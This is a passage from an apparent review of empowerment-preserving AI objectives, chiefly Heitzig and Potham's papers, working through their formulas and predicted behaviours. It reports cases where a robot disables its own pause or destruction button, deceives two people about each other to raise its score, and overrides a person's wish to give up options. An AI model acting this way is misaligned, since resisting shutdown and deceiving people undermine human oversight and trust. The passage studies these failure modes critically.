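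Two features of the set-up also limit what the rates mean outside the grid. The program that generated the layouts looked for places where the user could start out trapped and put boxes next to them, so conflicts over space may be more common than usual. The program that estimates empowerment tries each first action equally often, then moves everyone, including the assistant, at random for two steps. It therefore measures how much room the bystander has where they end up, but not how the trained assistant would respond to their actions.

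The obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. The paper reports a test of this on 110 other layouts. In 106 of them, the assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. Rewarding the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those cases and made no significant difference to it in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result.

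Adding up people's empowerment can also hide a serious loss. If the user rises from 2 bits to 3 while a bystander falls from 1 bit to 0, the total stays at 3 bits, so the assistant has no reason to avoid the change even though the bystander loses their only choice. Adding square roots instead gives 2.41 before and 1.73 after, so the assistant would refuse. But it would still accept the bystander's loss if the change left the user with more than 5.83 bits.

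### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham's two papers change both the measure of power and the way of adding it up. The later one, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives from axioms much of what the first had chosen as a matter of design. Both begin with a list of goals a person might have, where a goal is a set of states the person might want the world to be in. The AI doesn't try to find out which goal the person has. For each goal g it estimates C(g), the discounted probability that the person would reach it if they wanted to. The person's power is then

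I = log2 [ sum over g of C(g)^ζ ]

The formula uses a power law because only that form ensures that delaying every goal equally never changes which of two situations ranks higher. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1 so that a few reliable choices are worth more than many unreliable ones, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. The logarithm lets power add up across independent areas of life.

If a person can reach any of k goals with certainty, their power and empowerment are both log2 k bits. The two measures differ when outcomes are uncertain or people make mistakes. These examples use an exponent of 2 and ignore discounting. In the last two, the person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option.

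| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Heitzig and Potham's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two certain outcomes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Box with 16 labelled keys | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Box with 16 scrambled keys | 4.00 | −4.00 |
| Menu of 19 options, with mistakes | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| Menu of 100 options, with mistakes | 6.64 | 1.51 |

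The scrambled box now gets a low score, as it should. An AI using this measure would also offer this person about 19 options instead of 100, because with a longer menu they too often miss the one they want.

### Adding up people and time

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log2 [ sum over people of 2^(−ξI) ]

where ξ sets how strongly the measure objects to inequality. People with little power dominate the sum, and someone with unlimited power drops out of it. In the example of the user and the bystander, with ξ at 1, the sum rises from 0.75 to 1.125, so P falls from 0.42 to −0.17. No gain for the user could make up for this, because the bystander's term alone is now 1.

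The protection weakens as more people stand to gain. Heitzig and Potham prove that taking a person's last bit can't be offset by gains to k others who also start with one bit, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. The 2025 paper sets ξ to 1, so the guarantee holds only when one other person gains. Two people who each rise from 1 bit to 3 outweigh a third who falls from 1 to 0, since the sum drops from 1.5 to 1.25. Protecting one person against the interests of a million others would require ξ to be about 20.

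To evaluate long-term power, the AI takes the discounted sum of 2^(−ηP) over all future moments, then the negative logarithm of that sum's expected value. A further exponent can make it more averse to uncertainty. The negative exponent −η favours steady power over time. If η is 1, two moments at 2 bits contribute 0.5, while one at 1 bit and one at 3 bits contribute 0.625, and a lower total is better. The designers chose this preference for steadiness, since the axioms would also have allowed a plain sum or a rule that favours unevenness.

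These formulas could be dangerous because every additional moment lowers the total, however powerful people are, so a shorter future can score better than a longer one. For one person with 1 bit at every step, a discount factor of 0.99 and all exponents set to 1, a future of 100 steps scores −4.99. A future that ends after the next step, with the person at 0 bits, scores −0.58. The AI would therefore prefer the world to end, unless its model still includes powerless people afterwards. Heitzig and Potham's worked cases do include them, because a permanent loss repeats forever, but the general definition also allows states at which everything stops.

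Additional people have a similar effect. Two people with 2 bits each give a P of 1, and a third with the same power lowers it to 0.42. Unless the list of people is fixed, this gives the AI a reason to discourage births. Heitzig and Potham expect population ethics to cause problems in very large settings, as it does for theories of welfare.

Finally, the AI maximises only softly. It usually picks the action with the best long-term score, and is less likely to pick others the worse they score. At the setting in the 2025 experiment, a one-bit drop in score makes an action 1/32 as likely. This limits the damage if the measure misses something important about power, but it also leaves some chance of a disastrous action. In the example with the switches, Heitzig and Potham point out that the robot might flip one that destroys the world.

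### What an AI with this objective would do

In the only experiment, reported in the 2025 paper, a robot shared a small grid with one simulated person, who could not open a locked door. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. With only one person in the grid, the experiment could not test how the objective handles conflicts between people. The other predictions come from small mathematical models or informal argument.

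Some of the predicted behaviour is desirable. In one model, a robot can perform either of two tasks, and a person has two buttons. If the robot commits to a meaning for each button, a fully rational person has 1 bit of power. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled, the person presses at random and has −1 bit, less than the 0 bits they would have if the robot did one of the tasks unasked. The robot therefore has a reason to make its behaviour predictable.

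The robot would also check instructions. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99, obeying at once gives each goal a value of 0.891. Asking for confirmation once raises this to 0.964, while asking twice gives 0.958. The 2025 paper's formula left out the delay of the first round, so the paper had the robot ask twice.

A robot that maximizes a person's empowerment may resist being switched off. In the 2026 model, the robot can disable its own pause button, and it does so if it expects the person to use the button too often. The more useful the robot is, the fewer pauses it tolerates. If its help raises the number of goals within the person's reach from 90 to 100, it tolerates being paused on up to about one step in 11. If its help raised the number from 50 to 100, the same formula would give a limit of about one step in 100. The robot usually disables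 a button that would destroy it, unless the person is very unlikely to press that button.

The objective is just as protective when people want to give up their own options. In another model, the robot decides whether a person may have a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person can reach 100 goals, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of their taking it is below about one in a million per step. This objective therefore treats choices that end all options much as Cannell's does.

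This objective can also favour deception. Suppose two people each decide whether to insist or yield. If both insist, each succeeds one time in six. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists always succeeds and the other succeeds a third of the time. If both yield, each succeeds three quarters of the time. People with accurate expectations end up with one insisting and one yielding. A robot that convinces each person that the other will insist gets both to yield, and with ξ at 1 its score rises from −3.32 to −1.83. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for leaving people with false beliefs about one another, but they say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable if they increase human power.

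The robot's preference for equality has exceptions. It splits resources equally if each person's power grows in proportion to their resources, but it may give everything to one person if power grows with the square of resources, because large holdings are then disproportionately useful.

### What the designers have to supply

In both papers, the AI needs a model of how people would behave for every goal they might have, though it doesn't need to know what anybody wants. The 2025 version assumes that people act from a mixture of habit and imperfect planning, and that they expect the robot to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. The 2026 version takes any model of behaviour as given.

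Errors in the AI's model of people can do damage. In the menu example, the AI offers 19 options to someone it believes to be 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. If the true figure is 2.7, the person's power is −1.6 bits, which is less than the 0 bits of having no choice. The best menu would then have had two options. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a model of people that is convenient for the AI but wrong.

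The list of goals matters as much. If it has one entry for good health and thirty for flavours of ice cream, having all thirty flavours available counts for more than being cured of an illness. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and describe an alternative in which every state of the world is a goal. The result then depends on how finely the model divides up the world, as it does with POWER.

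They also suggest a compromise that Cannell's critics might prefer: weighting the goals by how likely the person is to have them, and updating the weights as the AI learns. Health would then outweigh ice cream for most people, and a considered wish to give something up could count for more than the options lost. The designers would have to decide how fast the AI learns. If it learns quickly, it becomes an assistant that infers goals and can fail by settling on the wrong one. If it learns slowly, it will keep protecting options the person has already decided to give up.
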